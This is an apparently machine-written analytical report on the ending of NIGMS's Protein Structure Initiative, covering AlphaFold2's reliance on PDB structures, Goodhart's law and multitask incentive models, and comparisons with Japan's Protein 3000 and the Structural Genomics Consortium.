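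The PSI's budget was too small to raise NIGMS's success rate much. Its $70 million a year would have supported about 200 average grants at a time, or about 50 new grants each year, since most run for four years. NIGMS estimated in 2014 that 100 extra grants would raise its success rate by about two percentage points, so 50 would raise it by about one. If the institute had committed all the money to new grants in a single year, the rate would have risen by about four points and then fallen back, because the money would have been tied up for the next three years. Lorsch wrote in a February 2015 post, collected in NIGMS's *Jon Lorsch*, that he wanted the PSI's money to support a lasting improvement instead of a one-year spike.

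By then the success rate for research project grants, most of them R01s, had already risen from 20% to 25%. The American Society for Cell Biology later credited Lorsch's decision to move money from large centers to R01s. Ending the PSI cannot have contributed much to that first rise, because most of the program's money had not yet become available for other grants.

### The new director's argument

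Lorsch gave his reasons in a January 2014 post in NIGMS's *Director’s Messages*. In the early 1990s, 99% of the institute's grant budget had gone to research that scientists proposed themselves. That share had since fallen to 80%, with the rest going to areas that NIGMS had chosen. He argued that nobody knows where the next big advance will come from, so the institute should spread its money over many questions and let scientists "follow their noses". He said he had nothing against teams, as long as scientists proposed the work.

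This argument would count against even a directed program with excellent targets. But Lorsch allowed exceptions for programs likely to have a major impact on a large part of biomedical research, such as those that provide new technology or shared equipment, and sometimes for time-limited efforts to get a new field going. Structural genomics was no longer a new field, so the PSI would have had to qualify on its impact. That depended on how useful it was to other biologists, and the 2007 panel had judged its usefulness harshly.

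The pharmacogenomics network, which studied how genes affect people's responses to drugs, lost its protected budget the same autumn, after receiving $404 million over 13 years. The September council heard that the network had achieved its goal and raised the standard of its field. Of the two programs, *Nature* called only the PSI controversial, so a large program could evidently lose its protection without having a bad reputation. But the network got more support during the transition. The council approved new funding for research centers, shared resources and a knowledge base while the network's scientists moved to ordinary grants. The PSI's reputation may be why it didn't get similar support.

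Petsko was thrilled that the program was ending and said, "Put a stake through its heart." Stefano Bertuzzi, who directed the American Society for Cell Biology and attended both council meetings as a member of the public, told *Nature* that ending whole programs was better than trimming all of them. His society's members stood to gain from more individual grants.

Steven Almo, a crystallographer at the Albert Einstein College of Medicine who led one of the centers, was disappointed that the program was stopping just as the new phase became productive. His group was working on immune system proteins that might become drugs or drug targets. He had a point, since a partnership has to choose its proteins and wait for the structures before it can do much of the biology, and five years is short for that. But NIGMS let the phase run to its planned end and then did not renew it. By 2013 the program's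 defenders were also asking for patience a second time, since Ian Wilson had asked critics in 2008 to wait two or three years for the benefits.

### How much each cause explains

The 2007 criticism explains almost all of the redesign, but it is much weaker as a direct cause of the closure, because the program survived it and had five more years to spend money on better targets. The falling success rate gave NIGMS a reason to look for money in 2013, and Lorsch's preference for individual grants probably explains why the program ended so quickly and completely. If the council had already decided that the PSI had run its course, another director might well have ended it too, perhaps with a gradual transition like the one for pharmacogenomics.

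The criticism probably also harmed the program indirectly, through the redesign. Almost no individual scientist would have applied to cover protein families, so that work needed its own program. Solving proteins that biologists already cared about made the PSI more useful but also easier to replace, because this work was much closer to what ordinary grants paid for. The advisory committee had noticed this overlap in January 2009, when it warned that more emphasis on biological questions would worsen the conflict with ordinary grantees.

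### After the PSI

Shortly after the announcement, Lorsch set up two committees to decide which of the PSI's resources to keep. One was made up of structural biologists and other researchers who used structures, and the other was made up of NIH staff who would work out how to act on the first committee's priorities. According to posts in NIGMS's *News*, they first met in December 2013 and expected to make recommendations within the year. In April 2014, NIGMS asked scientists which resources had mattered most to them, whether or not the PSI had paid for them.

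The institute's later plans were mostly for services that many laboratories could share. In September 2013, the council approved shared access to cryo-electron microscopes, which image frozen molecules and don't need crystals. In 2015, the institute prepared stable funding for the synchrotron beamlines it already supported, according to NIGMS's *Research Resources*. Both plans served scientists who had their own grants and had chosen their own proteins.

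The structures stayed in the Protein Data Bank, where they cost little to keep, though RCSB PDB (2014) lists the PSI's approaching end among the funding challenges the archive discussed with its advisers. The production centers were harder to preserve because their value lay in trained staff and robots that needed a steady supply of work. In April 2015, NIGMS used *Comment on Potential New Resources for Protein Expression* (2015) to ask whether biologists would want a central facility to make proteins for them, as the PSI's centers had done for years. On June 12, with the last phase almost over, NIGMS was still asking whether membrane protein work needed special support.

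## Did AI structure prediction change the verdict?

Five years after the Protein Structure Initiative (PSI) closed, AlphaFold2 came close to reaching the initiative's long-range goal by a different method. The AI system, built by Google's AI laboratory DeepMind, predicts a protein's structure from its sequence. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans et al., 2021) reports that AlphaFold2's median error along the protein's backbone was 0.96 ångströms in the 2020 round of CASP, the blind prediction contest, compared with 2.8 for the next best method. AlphaFold2 learned from the structures in the Protein Data Bank, some of which the PSI had paid for. Some structural genomics scientists have since argued that the field's critics judged it too early.

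### What AlphaFold2 learned from the archive

AlphaFold2 first searches databases of billions of sequences for relatives of the protein and aligns them. When two amino acids touch in the folded protein, a mutation in one often goes with a mutation in the other, so the alignment contains hints about which parts of the chain lie close together. A neural network uses these hints to estimate the relative positions of each pair of amino acids, and a second stage computes the atoms' coordinates. The network can also use solved structures of relatives as templates, but it often does well without them.

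It learned to do this from PDB structures released by the end of April 2018. It predicted each structure from its sequence, and the training procedure adjusted the network to reduce the error. Jumper and colleagues then used the trained network to predict the structures of about 350,000 more proteins, kept the confident predictions, and trained a new network from scratch on both these and the PDB structures.

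Prediction accuracy depended on sequence data as well as known structures. It fell substantially for proteins with fewer than about 30 usable related sequences in the alignment. Leaving out two large sequence databases lowered the average contest score by about 6 points out of 100. Those databases drew partly on surveys of environmental DNA and were unconnected to the PSI.

The PDB holds many near-duplicates because laboratories keep returning to popular proteins. To stop these from dominating the training, Jumper and colleagues grouped chains at 40% sequence identity and drew from every group equally often. If one group has 200 structures and another has only one, the network trains on that one as often as on the other 200 combined. Another structure of the popular protein therefore adds very little, while the first structure from a new family adds a whole group. Modelers still use this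 rule. *AgentFold* (2026), for instance, applies a version of it to pick a varied training set of just 1,000 chains.

The number of distinct structures, which NIGMS had promised, was a poor guide to this kind of value. Three related proteins with about 45% sequence identity to one another counted as three distinct structures, but AlphaFold2's training would group them and give them the combined weight of one. The number of novel structures would have been a better guide.

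### Fewer new families

Structural genomics centers were unusually good at solving the first structure in a protein family, and nobody has fully replaced them. *Structural Genomics' Role in Innovative Structure Characterization* (Chandonia and Brenner, 2023) reports that centers worldwide peaked at about 25 first-in-family structures a month between 2003 and 2007, when ordinary laboratories solved about as many. Together, these were about 10% of all new structures. Laboratories now solve more than 1,000 structures a month, but only about 20 are the first in their family, the lowest number in two decades.

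Their 2006 study found a flat rate of about 20 a month, probably because Pfam did not yet list many of the new families. If so, the centers raised the rate. But Pfam may still be missing some of the newest families, in which case today's rate is somewhat higher than 20.

*How AI Impacts the Quest for Knowledge* (Mohnen and Gans, 2026) compared 530,495 proteins before and after AlphaFold2's release. For proteins that AlphaFold2 predicts confidently along their whole length, deposits of experimental structures rose by 41%, but first structures of unsolved proteins did not rise. New folds and first structures in a sequence group became less common. AlphaFold2 may have contributed to this decline, though some decline was likely anyway because laboratories had already solved structures in many of the important families. The effect on the archive as a whole may be small, since *How Artificial Intelligence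 Shapes Science* (Hill and Stein, 2026) found that the overall rate of structure determination had barely changed.

Mohnen and Gans argue that a laboratory has little reason to solve an unusual structure, because it gets little of the benefit if that structure improves a later prediction system. That is a good argument for a directed program, which can fund work that helps everyone a little. But Mohnen and Gans did not measure how much the PSI's structures had helped AlphaFold2.

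Chandonia and Brenner make the stronger claim that training the new prediction methods required a large number of families with known structures. They offer no test of this in their one-page conference abstract, but other researchers have run experiments that come close to one.

### Would AlphaFold2 have worked without the PSI?

The direct test would be to retrain AlphaFold2 without the PSI's structures. Nobody seems to have published this test, although it would be affordable. *OpenFold* (Ahdritz, Bouatta and colleagues, 2024) describes a copy of AlphaFold2 that anyone can train. It reached about 90% of its final accuracy in 3% of the full training time, so the team used short runs to train many versions on reduced data.

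The full set had about 132,000 different protein chains. The PSI's nearly 7,000 structures would be roughly 5% of that. *Structural genomics and the Protein Data Bank* gives a higher total of more than 9,400, which would be roughly 7%. At least some of the PSI's structures were probably in AlphaFold2's training data, according to *AlphaFold Models of Small Proteins Rival the Accuracy of Solution NMR Structures*, which examined proteins solved at one of the PSI's centers.

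Ahdritz and colleagues first chose smaller sets of chains at random. They then removed whole categories of shape, using a classification that sorts protein domains into 1,385 folds, 42 broader architectures and four classes. The scores below run from 0 to 1 and measure how well the distances between nearby atoms match the experimental structure.

| Training data | Chains | Score |
| --- | --- | --- |
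| Everything | about 132,000 | 0.83 |
| Random sample | 10,000 | just over 0.81 |
| Random sample | 1,000 | 0.64 |
| All folds except 100 held out for testing | not given | 0.81 |
| Half of those folds | not given | 0.79 |
| A tenth of those folds | about 6,400 | 0.68 |
| A twentieth of those folds | about 2,000 | 0.57 |
| Almost only helices | 15,400 | 0.69 |
| Almost only sheets | 21,100 | 0.71 |

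Variety mattered more than number. The 6,400 chains from a tenth of the folds gave worse results than 5,000 random chains, and the 21,100 chains made almost entirely of sheets did much worse than 10,000 random ones. This supports Chandonia and Brenner's general point. But the archive had far more variety than the network needed for a good average score, since removing half of the folds lowered that score by only 0.02. Ahdritz and colleagues concluded that AlphaFold2 is "hardly constrained by the size or diversity of the PDB".

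The random samples are little help in judging the PSI, because a random 10,000 chains would still include about 500 from its centers. Removing folds is more informative. It excludes every structure with a given fold, no matter who solved it, but other laboratories would still have solved proteins with many of the same folds without the PSI. The PSI contributed only about a fifth of the world's novel structures in the first years of its production phase, so it is very unlikely to have been the only source of half the folds. Leaving out its structures would therefore probably have lowered the average score by less than 0.02.

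That estimate has two weaknesses. The average can hide failures on unusual proteins, which the PSI deliberately chose. The reduced versions also trained too briefly to learn the rarer local shapes, whereas a fully trained OpenFold scores about 0.90. Nobody knows how close to that score a small training set could get. *Fold-switching proteins push the boundaries of conformational ensemble prediction* (2026) describes another retraining experiment, in which a version of AlphaFold2 trained without proteins' alternative shapes predicted 57% of them correctly but did poorly on large changes.

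The second is that Ahdritz and colleagues started with a finished design, which DeepMind's researchers had developed with the whole archive available for training and testing. The experiments show that AlphaFold2 can learn from few structures, but researchers may have needed many more to invent it.

Better design made a large difference. OpenFold scored 0.64 after training on 1,000 chains, slightly above the 0.62 that the first AlphaFold achieved in the 2018 contest, though on different proteins. Ahdritz and colleagues say the first AlphaFold was trained on over 100,000 chains. *A Review of Deep Learning Methods for Antibodies* gives 29,427, after AlphaFold's developers removed closely related chains. By either figure, the new design needed only a small fraction of the data.

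The PSI therefore probably made AlphaFold2 a little better, and perhaps made it possible a little earlier. The evidence doesn't support the claim that AlphaFold2 depended on the PSI.

### Test proteins for the prediction contest

The PSI also helped modelers by supplying CASP with unpublished structures. *Critical assessment of methods of protein structure prediction*, an overview of the 2006 round, reports that the organizers used to request these from individual laboratories around the world. A typical laboratory could offer a single protein, and some didn't solve theirs in time. In 2006 the large centers agreed to deposit finished structures and have the PDB hold them back for three weeks while modelers made their predictions. This prevented late withdrawals and nearly all leaks.

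PSI centers supplied over 80% of the proteins used in the CASP contest from 2002 to 2014, according to Kryshtafovych, Albrecht and colleagues in *Target highlights from the first post-PSI CASP experiment*. That figure may be slightly too high. In 2004, all structural genomics projects together supplied only "more than half". *New tools and expanded data analysis capabilities at the protein structure prediction center* lists the Structural Genomics Consortium, which was not part of the PSI, among the four main contributors in 2006. But modelers clearly relied on the PSI for most of their tests.

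When the PSI ended, the CASP organizers had to go back to asking many laboratories for targets. *Target highlights in CASP13* and *Protein target highlights in CASP15* describe how this worked in later rounds.

| Round | Proteins and complexes | Main sources |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2006 | 104 | Four structural genomics centers, three of them in the PSI |
| 2014 | 100 | PSI centers |
| 2016 | 82 | 33 groups in 17 countries |
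| 2018 | 75 offered, 67 kept | 36 groups in 14 countries |
| 2022 | 103 offered, 93 assessed | 48 groups in 14 countries |

The supply of proteins for the contest dipped and then recovered. The proteins in 2016 were also very varied, including human, viral and membrane proteins, which the organizers considered vital for a thorough test. DeepMind's two successes came in 2018 and 2020, after the PSI had closed, so the contest did not need the program's help to show how good AlphaFold was. The PSI made the earlier rounds easier to run, when modelers were still working out which methods were promising.

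Supplying proteins for the contest was also a small part of the program's work. The contest used about 100 proteins every two years, while the centers solved about 1,100 structures in that time. Supplying them was worth doing, but it could justify only a program about a tenth of the PSI's size.

### Was the panel wrong?

In *The evolution of structural genomics* (2022), Standley, Nakanishi and colleagues argue that critics were too hasty in judging Japan's Protein 3000, a program similar to the PSI that also met its target and drew similar criticism. They argue that deep learning methods depended directly on the PDB's coverage of protein shapes, and that this coverage was the explicit goal of structural genomics. Standley worked at the Japanese branch of the PDB during the project, so he knew it well but was hardly neutral.

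Their best example doesn't involve AI. In 2008 biologists knew that mice without a protein called Zc3h12a developed severe immune disease, but didn't know what the protein did. Standley found that it weakly matched another protein of unknown function, whose structure he and his colleagues credit to Protein 3000. The amino acids the two proteins shared formed a cluster like the one at the active site of certain RNA-cutting enzymes. Experiments then confirmed that Zc3h12a cuts RNA. A laboratory that chose only interesting proteins would probably never have solved the matching structure. This is a benefit of broad coverage, but one case can't show how often such benefits occur.

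The argument that AlphaFold2 vindicated the PSI is partly right. Computers now model most proteins from a varied sample of solved structures, as the PSI's planners had hoped. But the planners' method needed a template in every family, while AlphaFold2 learned general patterns from all the solved structures and could apply them to families with no structure in its training data. Once that worked, the planners' reason for aiming at thousands of new structures no longer applied.

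AlphaFold2 also tested whether biologists wanted structures of little-studied proteins. Hill and Stein found that basic research on proteins with no structural information before AlphaFold grew by 15% to 40% relative to proteins that already had a structure. The planners were evidently right that biologists would use such structures if they were accurate and easy to find. The 2007 panel underestimated this demand. But Hill and Stein found no sign so far that early drug development was moving towards these proteins, which fits what drug companies had told the panel about the PSI.

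The panel's doubts about rough models still look justified. Biologists got accurate models because of a better prediction method, and the PSI had spent little on modeling. If AlphaFold2 vindicates anyone from the program's early years, it is probably Sali, who saw the value of better methods in 1998.

### Did prediction make the goal obsolete?

By July 2022, a public database held more than 200 million AlphaFold2 predictions, which came close to meeting the PSI's long-range goal of making most proteins' structures easy to obtain. Nair and colleagues estimated that experiments would have needed at least 16 years to cover just the proteins known in 2008.

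The predictions are also much more accurate than the PSI's models for distant relatives. Jumper and colleagues tested AlphaFold2 on 3,144 recently solved chains with no template above 40% identity in the training data, and its median backbone error was 1.46 ångströms. Homology models built from distant templates sometimes had more than half of their atoms misplaced by over 3.5 ångströms. *The transformative impact of AI-enabled AlphaFold 3* reports that the share of amino acids in human proteins with structural coverage rose from 48% to 76%, and that the number of proteins with no coverage fell from 5,027 to 29.

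For most proteins, there is now little reason to solve a structure just to learn its general shape. The remaining gaps, such as how proteins bind their partners and change shape, are close to the ones the panel complained about in 2007. Standley and colleagues tested a version of AlphaFold made for complexes, and it got three right out of 25 antibodies bound to their targets. PSI:Biology, which moved the centers towards complexes and membrane proteins, therefore looks better in hindsight than the plan to cover every family.

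### What a funder could have known in 2007

A funder in 2007 could see that modelers relied on the PSI for test proteins, because the contest's organizers said so in print. By July 2008 modelers were also saying that more structures would help them improve their methods. Schwede and colleagues made the reasonable point, without the benefit of hindsight, that the growing collection offered "opportunities for developing better modeling methods".

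Nobody could have known how large the benefit would be or when it would come. Researchers had long used neural networks to predict protein structures, but Jumper and colleagues note that the networks had only recently begun to improve the predictions. AlphaFold2 arrived in 2020, long after the two or three years Wilson had asked critics to wait.

A funder who took this possible benefit seriously would also have run a different program, one that rewarded novel structures over distinct ones and spent more on the modelers who were supposed to use them. Continuing to pay for 3,000 distinct structures was a weak bet on better prediction, even though prediction did improve.

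## Why do output counts mislead some programs and not others?

The managers of the Human Genome Project also tracked progress by counting output, and biologists started using the results at once. Since the 1970s, economists, psychologists and management scholars have identified several reasons why a measure stops tracking what people care about. Those reasons help explain why counting output worked better for the genome project than for the PSI.

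### Measures under pressure

In 1971 the British authorities adopted a new way of controlling money and credit. Goodhart (1984), in *Problems of Monetary Management*, called the experience troublesome and drew general lessons from it. His law, first stated in 1975, is that any "observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone tries to use it to control something.

Steele (1999), in *What is Goodhart's Law?*, uses wedding rings to show how a real correlation can stop holding once someone tries to use it for control. Ring sales in April may well predict weddings in June, and births a year or so later. But a government that restricted ring sales to slow population growth would fail, because couples can marry without rings and have children without marrying.

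Most people know a simpler but overly strong version, that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. If that were always true, no program could safely set a numerical target. *Robustness to fundamental uncertainty in AGI alignment* (2018) credits the wording to Strathern in 1997 and illustrates the idea with a bounty on rats in French colonial Hanoi. Officials paid for each rat's tail, so the catchers cut off the tails and let the rats go to breed.

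*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) quotes the psychologist Donald Campbell on two separate dangers. The more people use a number to make decisions, the more pressure there is to corrupt the number, and the more it distorts the work it is supposed to monitor. In Hanoi the number became inaccurate, because a tail no longer meant a dead rat. But the work can be distorted even when the number stays accurate. When managers at an American employment office rated staff by how many people they placed in jobs, the placements were real, but the staff concentrated on the easiest cases and neglected the people who most needed help. The PSI was much more like the employment office than like Hanoi.

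*On the folly of rewarding A, while hoping for B* (Kerr, 1995), an update of a 1975 article, collects cases from many kinds of organization. For instance, universities hope professors will teach well but reward them almost entirely for research. Kerr blames a fascination with "objective" criteria and too much attention to work that is easy to see, both of which also fit the PSI.

He adds that managers sometimes get exactly what they wanted, whatever they claim to have wanted. This also fits the PSI. Its advisers had openly put structures ahead of function, so to that extent NIGMS rewarded structures because it wanted them.

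Kerr thinks numerical standards may work in "highly predictable areas" of an organization but tend to displace the real goal elsewhere. Much of a protein production line became predictable, including its costs and success rates. It was much harder to predict what a given structure would teach biologists.

### Four ways a proxy fails

Manheim and Garrabrant sort these failures by mechanism. They write *G* for the goal and *M* for the measure that stands in for it.

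*Regressional* failure happens because no measure is perfect. If *M* equals *G* plus random error, selecting the highest scores also selects for large positive errors. If *G* and the error both average zero and vary equally, something that scores 2 on the measure has an expected true value of only 1. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of choosing basketball players by height alone. Height helps, but the tallest candidates will usually not be the best players. Discounting high scores can allow for this, but it doesn't make the measure itself more accurate.

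*Extremal* failure happens when someone pushes the measure beyond the range where it worked. A wind gauge may be accurate up to the speed it was built for but read too low in a hurricane. The change can be sudden, which makes it harder to anticipate than ordinary error.

*Causal* failure happens when someone raises the measure in a way that doesn't advance the goal. Scores on two school tests may agree closely because both reflect what students know. If a teacher drills students in test-taking, scores on both tests rise, but they become a worse measure of what students know.

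In *adversarial* failure, other people respond to the measure in pursuit of their own aims. The usual example is a reward for dead cobras in colonial India, which supposedly led people to breed cobras.

All four probably affected the PSI, but the causal kind explains the most. In an ordinary laboratory, scientists usually start with a question about a protein, which leads them both to solve its structure and to work out what the structure means. Before 2000, new structures and new biology therefore tended to arrive together. The PSI paid for structures without the questions, which weakened the connection even though nobody was cheating.

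The small study of pilot-phase citations fits this account, since novelty attracted extra citations for ordinary laboratories' structures but not for the PSI's.

How badly a proxy fails also matters. In *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024) distinguish a weak form of the law, in which pushing a measure too far is useless, from a strong form, in which it does harm. They prove that the difference depends on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are, and that optimizing hard can do harm if such gaps are common enough. The PSI looks like the weak form, because an unneeded structure did no damage in the archive and the main loss was the other work the money could have funded.

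### Two tasks and one measure

Holmstrom and Milgrom (1991), in *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses*, worked out how strongly an employer should reward the part of a job it can measure when it can't measure the rest. Their leading example was a dispute over paying teachers according to students' test scores. Supporters expected teachers to work harder, while opponents expected them to drop creative thinking, writing and anything else the tests left out.

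The model has an employer (the principal) and a worker (the agent), and uses the following notation.

- *t* = (*t*₁, …, *t*ₙ) is the effort that the agent puts into each task.
- *C*(*t*) is what this effort costs the agent.
- *B*(*t*) is the benefit to the principal, which may be impossible to observe.
- *x* = μ(*t*) + ε is measured performance, which depends on effort and on random errors ε with covariance matrix Σ.
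- *w* = αᵀ*x* + β is the agent's pay, where β is a fixed wage and α is the reward for each unit of measured performance.
- *r* is how strongly the agent dislikes risk.

The agent chooses *t* to maximize αᵀμ(*t*) − *C*(*t*). Knowing this, the principal chooses α to maximize their joint gain, *B*(*t*) − *C*(*t*) − ½*r*αᵀΣα. The last term is the cost of making the agent's income depend on luck.

Now take two tasks, only one of which the principal can measure, and let measured performance equal effort plus error. If the agent does some of both tasks, the best reward for the measured one is

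α₁ = (*B*₁ − *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂) / (1 + *r*σ₁²(*C*₁₁ − *C*₁₂²/*C*₂₂))

*B*₁ and *B*₂ are the benefits of a little more effort on each task. *C*₁₁ and *C*₂₂ are the rates at which each task becomes more burdensome as the agent does more of it, and *C*₁₂ is the amount that work on one task adds to the burden of the other. σ₁² is the variance of the measurement error.

The important term is *B*₂*C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. The agent gets no reward for the unmeasured task, so they do it only as long as it is worthwhile for its own sake. If the tasks compete for time, each extra unit of effort on the measured task leads the agent to cut effort on the unmeasured one by *C*₁₂/*C*₂₂. The principal loses *B*₂ for every unit cut.

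In a hypothetical example, let *B*₁ = 1, *B*₂ = 2, *C*₁₁ = *C*₂₂ = 1 and *C*₁₂ = ½, with no measurement error. An extra unit of measured work is worth 1, but it draws half a unit away from unmeasured work, so the principal also loses ½ × 2 = 1. The best reward is therefore zero, even though the measure is perfectly accurate. If *B*₂ were 3, the principal would do best to penalize measured output. If the tasks did not compete (*C*₁₂ = 0), the best reward would be 1, the full value of the measured work.

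Holmstrom and Milgrom also prove a more general result for a home builder. The owner can measure whether the builder finishes on time but not the builder's attention to detail, and a job with no attention to detail is worthless. If the builder can shift effort freely between the two, the best contract is a fixed payment with no bonus for speed, even if the builder doesn't mind risk. The result assumes that the builder will do some good work without a bonus, which is probably true of most scientists too.

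The cited evidence is indirect but fits the argument. Electronics companies tended to employ their own salespeople, usually on weaker incentives, in districts where each person's sales were hard to measure, and to use independent agents on commission elsewhere. This suggests that businesses avoid strong rewards when they can't measure performance well, though it doesn't show how much unmeasured work a strong reward would have displaced.

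A PSI production center also had two tasks, to solve structures and to be useful to biologists. NIGMS could count the structures but didn't pay a bonus for each one, so α₁ here means the effect of another structure on a center's milestones and its chances of further funding. The model predicts what Raymond Stevens feared in 2005, that technology would lose out to production.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also advise dividing the work, so that one worker has the tasks that are easy to measure and another has those that are hard to measure. NIGMS did some of this by funding specialized centers alongside the production centers. But follow-up research on the proteins' functions fell mostly to scientists outside the program, who had no obligation to do it.

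The model also assumes that the principal knows *B*, the value of each kind of work. The 2007 panel thought NIGMS had misjudged that value. If the panel was right, a weaker reward for structures would have fixed only part of the problem.

### An invented choice between easy and hard structures

A hypothetical center with $10 million can solve either 200 easy structures, each worth 1 unit to biology, or 20 hard ones, each worth 20 units. These numbers are invented.

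| Plan | Structures | Cost of each | Total value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All easy | 200 | $50,000 | 200 |
| All hard | 20 | $500,000 | 400 |

The easy plan produces ten times as many structures as the hard plan but only half the value. A manager who compares cost per structure would also favor the easy plan, because the budget is fixed.

The ranking by value depends on how many easy structures a hard one is worth, and nobody can look that number up. A hard structure costs ten times as much as an easy one, so the hard plan is better only if each hard structure is worth more than ten easy ones. If it is worth only eight, the hard plan yields 160 units and the easy plan is better. Managers who count structures never have to estimate this number, which is one reason counting is attractive.

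The easy structures may also differ in value. Suppose that 40 of them open up large protein families and are worth 3 units each, while the other 160 are worth half a unit each, so the total is still 200 units. The center can buy the best 40 for $2 million and spend the other $8 million on 16 hard structures. Those 56 structures are worth 440 units, more than either plan in the table. The PSI's returns also fell as the centers moved from the largest families to smaller ones, although less steeply.

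The difference in cost was probably less than tenfold. According to NIGMS's 2007 plan, a protein nominated by an outside scientist took 1.5 to 4.5 times as much effort as the average structure. Nominated proteins were therefore the better use of money if their value exceeded the average by a larger factor than that, but nobody measured their value. Structures from ordinary laboratories had about twice as many citations as the PSI's, but that ratio falls within the range, so it doesn't show whether nominated proteins were worth the extra effort.

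### The genome had an end

The Human Genome Project set out in 1990 to read all roughly 3 billion bases of human DNA by 2005. Its laboratories agreed that finished sequence should contain no more than one error in 10,000 bases. In April 2003 they announced that they had finished about 99% of the part of the genome that contains most of the genes, at a cost of about $2.7 billion in 1991 dollars. The next year they reported 341 remaining gaps and an error rate of about one in 100,000 bases, a tenth of the rate the standard allowed.

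The Human Genome Project's standard mattered because the laboratories could have raised their count more easily without it. In June 2000 the project announced a draft that covered most of the genome but had many gaps and errors. If only the number of bases had mattered, the laboratories could have stopped there.

Even this project left the hardest part until last, skipping long stretches of repetitive DNA, about 8% of the genome, which other scientists finished sequencing only in 2022. But everybody knew roughly how much was missing and where. The PSI's managers couldn't tell as clearly how much they had left to do, because estimates of the number of protein families kept changing.

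The project's users were also ready to use its output. Scientists hunting for disease genes had been reading DNA piece by piece, and from 1996 the large laboratories released new sequence within about a day. A gene hunter could use a newly sequenced region even if the people who sequenced it had no interest in the disease being studied. The count of bases measured how much of the promised resource people could already use, though it didn't measure progress in medicine, which was slower than many supporters had promised.

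### Protein 3000

Japan's national structural genomics program, the National Project on Protein Structural and Functional Analyses, ran from April 2002 to March 2007. People called it Protein 3000, after its target. The research institute RIKEN was to solve the structures of at least 2,500 proteins, and eight groups of universities and laboratories were to solve another 500 on seven biological themes.

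The target of 3,000 was ambiguous. At the start, KEK, Japan's accelerator laboratory, described the goal as "3000 structures or unique folds". Solving 3,000 structures of any kind was well within reach, but finding 3,000 new folds would have been impossible, because the classification that the OpenFold team later used for its experiments contained only 1,385.

The program beat its target easily. According to NPPSFA's *Project Overview*, the scientists determined 4,517 structures, published 4,195 papers and filed 403 patent applications for 58 billion yen, or roughly $500 million at the exchange rates of the time. That comes to about $110,000 per structure, compared with $211,000 in the PSI's pilot phase. The official total included 594 structures that were not in the Protein Data Bank when the program ended, so other scientists could not yet get them. Standley and colleagues give only 3,199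 entries in the archive, which raises the cost to about $160,000 per structure.

Standley and colleagues also credit Protein 3000 with 1,192 unique protein families, about twice the PSI's 597. This comparison is probably unfair to the PSI, because 597 matches Chandonia and Brenner's count of the PSI's novel structures, not families, by early 2005, before the production phase began. In Chandonia and Brenner's data, RIKEN's proteins were the first in their family to have a solved structure much less often than the PSI's were.

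The Japanese program met its numerical target but still drew fierce criticism, which reached *Nature* in 2006. It was the most expensive life science project the Japanese government had funded, and part of the dispute concerned how the money was distributed. Standley and colleagues add that the benefits were slow to appear because many of the proteins had no known function.

The sociologist Masato Fukushima spent three years studying what went wrong. *A sociological inquiry into the construction of policy and scientific community* (Fukushima, 2014) traces the criticism to several conflicts, including rivalry between research groups with different approaches and a dispute between ministries. Scientists also disagreed about the basic premise of structural genomics, and the press and industry often didn't understand what the project was for.

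Fukushima interviewed some of the project's most important leaders and found that its original plan had changed. According to the project's record in KAKEN, Japan's database of publicly funded research, that plan was for an international facility where visiting scientists could use magnetic resonance machines. Political and institutional pressures quickly turned it into a national project with a numerical target, which left some of the people involved confused and resentful. A shared facility would have served users who brought their own proteins, but success was now judged by the count rather than by how useful the project was to them.

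Some researchers would have resented the project's large share of the budget whatever it produced, so not all of the criticism was about the count. But the target did little to help the project's defenders, because nobody who doubted the value of the structures would be persuaded by having 4,517 of them instead of 3,000.

Japanese officials had already begun to change course. MEXT's *タンパク質研究戦略推進作業部会報告書の概要* (2006), a summary of a science ministry working group's report, described Western programs as concentrating on difficult but important proteins. That overstated the PSI's focus on such proteins, since it was then spending most of its production effort on broad coverage. Japan's next program started in 2007 and chose proteins that were hard to solve and mattered to medicine, industry or basic biology. The Council for Science and Technology's *事後評価票* (2011), an official evaluation of that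 program, records that it appointed program directors because of lessons from Protein 3000. One of their main jobs was to get researchers who solved structures to work with those who studied function.

### A list drawn up with the sponsors

The Structural Genomics Consortium (SGC), which started work in 2003 and 2004, also produced structures in large numbers. But a structure counted towards its goals only if the protein was on a list that the SGC had drawn up with the companies, governments and foundations that funded the consortium. The list had about 3,000 proteins by 2007.

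The Structural Genomics Consortium produced fewer structures than the PSI. Perkel reported 180 from about its first 18 months of deposits, and the total had reached 1,195 by 2013. Lee, Atienza-Herrero and colleagues (2009), in *SGC*, put its share of the world's novel structures in 2008 at 20.5%. Some of them worked at the consortium, and definitions of "novel" vary too much for a direct comparison with the PSI's share. Still, 20.5% is large for a program with about a third of the PSI's budget.

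In 2014 the research institute RAND Europe and Canada's Institute on Governance evaluated the consortium. According to RAND Europe's *Evaluation of the Structural Genomics Consortium*, the consortium commissioned the study to find out how its open-access model benefited its partners and other researchers. *Reflections on the Future of Pharmaceutical Public-Private Partnerships*, which uses the evaluation as a case study, treats outputs, outcomes and wider impacts as separate questions. The outputs it lists include the structures, 98 antibodies, and 17 chemical probes and similar compounds. A chemical probe is a small molecule that acts on one protein, so that researchers can block the protein in a cell and see what changes. The evaluation was less independent than the 2007 panel because the consortium commissioned it, but it did not assume that the structures were useful just because they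 had been produced.

Outside scientists wanted the consortium's materials. *Open Access Target Validation Is a More Efficient Way*, the consortium's own account, reports that the consortium has sent out tens of thousands of DNA clones and thousands of inhibitor samples, and that hundreds of academic papers report using what it made. The PSI's repository sent out only a few dozen plasmids in its first two years. The consortium's totals cover a much longer period, but the gap is very large.

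Having users on the list did not guarantee that structures would lead to drugs. *The SGC beyond structural genomics* acknowledges that the promise of using structures to design useful compounds "remains largely unfulfilled". The consortium responded in its fourth funding phase by expanding its output from structures to packages that also included reagents, tests and data, for proteins with a genetic link to disease. SGC (2024) says that its focus has moved from structures to chemical probes for little-studied human proteins. More recently it has built a shared data platform and run open contests for machine-learning methods, according to SGC (2026), and it still offers new partners a say in its direction.

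A probe takes much more work than a structure, so the consortium's shift toward probes would have looked like a steep drop on a chart of annual output. The consortium could make this change because its sponsors were also its users and could tell that a structure alone was often not enough. The companies have kept paying, which is better evidence of the consortium's success than its own account. But they share the cost with governments and charities, so each company may need only a modest benefit to stay.

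### When a count works

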